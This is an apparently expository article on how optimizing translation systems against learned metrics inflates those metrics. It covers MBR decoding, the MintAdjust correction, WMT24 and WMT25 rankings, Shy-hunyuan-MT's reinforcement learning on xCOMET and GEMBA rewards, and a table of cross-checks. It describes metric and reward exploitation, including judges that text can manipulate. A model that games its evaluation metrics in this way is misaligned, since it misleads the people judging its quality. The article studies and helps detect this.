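To study data filtering, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Gemma-2B, a small general language model, each on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They trained one on random pairs and the others on the pairs that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all used without references. For English to Chinese, each filtered model got the best score on the metric that had selected its data. They say the other language pairs show similar patterns, but the results for those pairs don't support this. From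 German to English, the model trained on MetricX's selection scored worse on MetricX than the one trained on random data. For both language pairs into English, CometKiwi's selection gave the best result on all nine scores, so it may simply have contained the best data.

The effect was clearer in MBR decoding, which used a metric to choose among candidate translations. Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation, generated 20 candidates per source. The table gives average scores for English to Chinese. Higher scores are better for every metric except MetricX.

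| Output | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

In this language pair, someone who chose translations with COMET would report an improvement if they checked them with xCOMET or MetricX, but a decline if they checked them with BLEU or chrF. Choosing with COMET also slightly lowered BLEURT scores, and vice versa. In the other three language pairs, choosing with either of these two metrics raised scores on the other.

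These averages don't show whether the scores of individual translations still mean the same thing, so Pombal and colleagues compared two improvements over greedy Tower-v2-7B. One used the 70-billion-parameter version, also with greedy decoding, and the other kept the small model but chose its outputs with COMET. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70 percent of sentences. With COMET selection, they did so for about 63 percent, and for about 33 percent COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time.

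Choosing with BLEURT similarly distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the close correlation between the two metrics (0.75), which results from similar training data and architectures. But correlation is as poor a predictor here as it was for ensembles. COMET correlated more closely with chrF (0.67) than with xCOMET (0.62), yet choosing by COMET lowered chrF and raised xCOMET.

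Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition. They measured GPT-4 and Tower-v2-70B, whose outputs were selected using COMET, against four systems that hadn't used COMET. Tower's advantage in COMET was larger than its advantage in human ratings justified. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with chrF, because GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than decoding. Human ratings of Tower's greedy output would have isolated the effect of selecting with COMET.

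### Predicting what the score should have been

MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, replaces the interfering metric's score with an estimate from other metrics. In their test the interfering metric was COMET:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection, here Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each one with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
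3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with those four metrics and let the forest predict their COMET scores.
5. Rank the systems by their average predicted score.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but usually gives 86 to translations with similar scores on the other metrics, the adjusted score is about 86. The method needs no human ratings.

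They tested it in 11 language pairs on Tower's WMT24 submission, which used COMET for MBR decoding. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is the average of $1-|p^h-p^m|$ over pairs of systems, where $p^h$ is the p-value for one system beating the other according to raters and $p^m$ is the same p-value according to the metric. If $p^m$ is 0, the strongest possible evidence that Tower is better, and $p^h$ is 0.7, that pair of systems contributes 0.3.

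| Score used for ranking | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust was the most accurate metric overall, but it beat uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001 against all systems and 0.007 against the strongest. It was less accurate than COMET for translation into Ukrainian (0.715 against 0.814) and more accurate for translation into Japanese (0.602 against 0.548). The other learned metrics did no better than COMET, the metric Tower had optimized, so switching to one of them would not have helped.

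Using only reference-based metrics as inputs raised the accuracy to 0.851, and also training the forest on all the other systems raised it to 0.866. However, Pombal and colleagues compared these variants on the test data itself, which favours variants that happen to fit that data. Simply averaging the reference-based metrics for each translation gave 0.846, so most of that gain came from the choice of metrics.

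The method also requires the evaluator to know which metric interfered. Its four inputs are somewhat inflated, and an exploit that they all overrate will get a high adjusted score. The forest treats any gain that only COMET detects as false, although COMET may sometimes be right. It also can't predict a score higher than the highest in its training data, so it may underrate a system that really is better. Pombal and colleagues tested one system and one interfering metric, and left models trained on a metric's preferences to future work.

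### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The WMT24 organizers had tried to avoid this kind of bias. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) explains that their automatic ranking averaged MetricX-23 and CometKiwi because the two metrics build on different pretrained models. Tower still came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them. *Tower v2* (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) claimed that the system outperformed GPT-4o, while the raters put GPT-4 first among the systems for English to Chinese.

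The learned metrics differed so little that agreement among four of them added little evidence beyond a single metric. In comparisons of Tower with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the four (COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) had identical accuracy to four decimal places in eight of the 11 language pairs. Presumably all four put Tower ahead with near certainty. That was right for translation into Czech, where their accuracy was 0.996, and mostly wrong for translation into Japanese, where it was 0.301. chrF's accuracy was 0.019 for Czech and 0.699 for Japanese.

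The system with the inflated scores in 2025 was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe training it by distillation and then reinforcement learning. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the reinforcement learning used GRPO with two rewards. One was the score from the largest xCOMET model, and the other was the score from GEMBA, which prompts a language model, here DeepSeek-V3, to rate translations.

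The automatic ranking combined five scores for most language pairs: a smaller xCOMET, MetricX-24, CometKiwi, and two GEMBA scores, one with GPT-4.1 as the judge and one with Command A. Three of the five were therefore closely related to parts of the reward. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), published in September, claimed state-of-the-art results in the competition. The human evaluation results followed in November. The table gives scores out of 100 for translation from English, with ranks that include the human reference translation.

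| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

The extreme case is Egyptian Arabic, where the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead of GPT-4.1, which raters scored at 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which probably explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's low human score. GEMBA's prompt names the target language, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the metric penalize output in the wrong variety.

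Outside such cases the model was good, and was the best system in its size class in 10 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the model's rewards may explain the gap between the rankings. But no one has published human ratings of the model from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the ratings whether that training helped or hurt.

Command A allows a closer comparison because the raters also judged a version tuned on preferences and decoded with MBR. The automatic ranking placed the tuned version higher in all eight language pairs where both versions received human scores. Raters agreed in six of them, including translation into Czech, where the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. The human score fell slightly for Czech to German, and it fell from 74.0 to 34.6 for translation into Egyptian Arabic.

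Other human evaluations also found real gains. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) reports that learned metrics mostly became unreliable for ranking systems once decoding had optimized them, yet raters still scored tuned re-ranking and MBR above the baseline. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* reports that human evaluation confirmed the improvements from preference training on a QE model. Scores can therefore be inflated even when translations have improved, and the metric alone can't show how much of the rise is real.

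### What each check can miss

| Check | Useful for finding | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned metric of another family | exploits specific to the reward | errors that learned metrics share |
| Word overlap | unrelated text, most wrong-language output | a wrong digit or name |
| Language and length statistics | off-target, endless or truncated output | false content of normal length, related languages |
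| Counts of repeated outputs | universal translations | bad outputs that differ for each source |
| LLM judge | errors of meaning | flaws it shares with the reward, text that manipulates it |
| Human raters | any visible error | rare errors, or those they don't check against the source |

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU have the advantage that few people now optimize them, but they are crude. In the WMT24 results that *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) lists, BLEU ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.663, compared with 0.833 for COMET. On individual segments, BLEU's accuracy was 0.515, the same as that of a control metric that uses only the reference, not the translation.

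A falling BLEU score doesn't prove that the output got worse, because a better paraphrase also lowers it, as the BLEURT-selected translations in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* showed. The same raters ranked translations selected by chrF below ordinary beam search for at least one language pair, so more overlap with the reference isn't a sign of quality either. The size of the drop is more informative. Scoring a second human translation against the reference shows roughly how much a good paraphrase can lower BLEU. The fall to zero in the hotel-review collapse was far larger than paraphrasing could explain.

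Language statistics produce false alarms as well as misses. Kocmi and colleagues flagged any system with more than 10 percent of its outputs apparently in the wrong language. This flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, but mainly because the program misidentified Serbian as Croatian or Bosnian. When they transcribed the same texts into Cyrillic, it identified them correctly. Output length can also mislead. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models often write more than a translation, for instance when a short input gives too little context, and that evaluations which ignore this penalize them unfairly. Someone has to read a long output to tell whether it contains a good translation with a comment attached.

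Counting repeated outputs takes almost no computation and would have exposed the hotel reviews at once. The count should ignore small differences such as capitalization.

An LLM judge is independent only if no one has used a similar judge to train the system or select its outputs. When Pombal and colleagues used two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose Chinese–English translations, each judge scored the translations it chose well above greedy output and the other judge's choices slightly above greedy output. COMET and chrF scores fell whichever judge chose. At WMT25, some participants had used GEMBA as a reward before the organizers used it for ranking.

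Human raters are the best check available, but their ratings can be noisy. At WMT25, the correlation between raters of the same translations was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. In the Serbian ratings, some raters marked every word as an error because the text was in Latin script, while obvious non-words went unmarked. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, reversing the official order on those documents.

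Since ratings are expensive, it makes sense to run the automatic checks on all outputs and have people read those where the results conflict. Such conflicts are likely to be common. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the WMT25 scores into ten equal groups for each metric, and 24 percent of translated paragraphs fell into groups at least six apart under different metrics. But an error that every metric fails to detect causes no conflict, so the raters also need a random sample.
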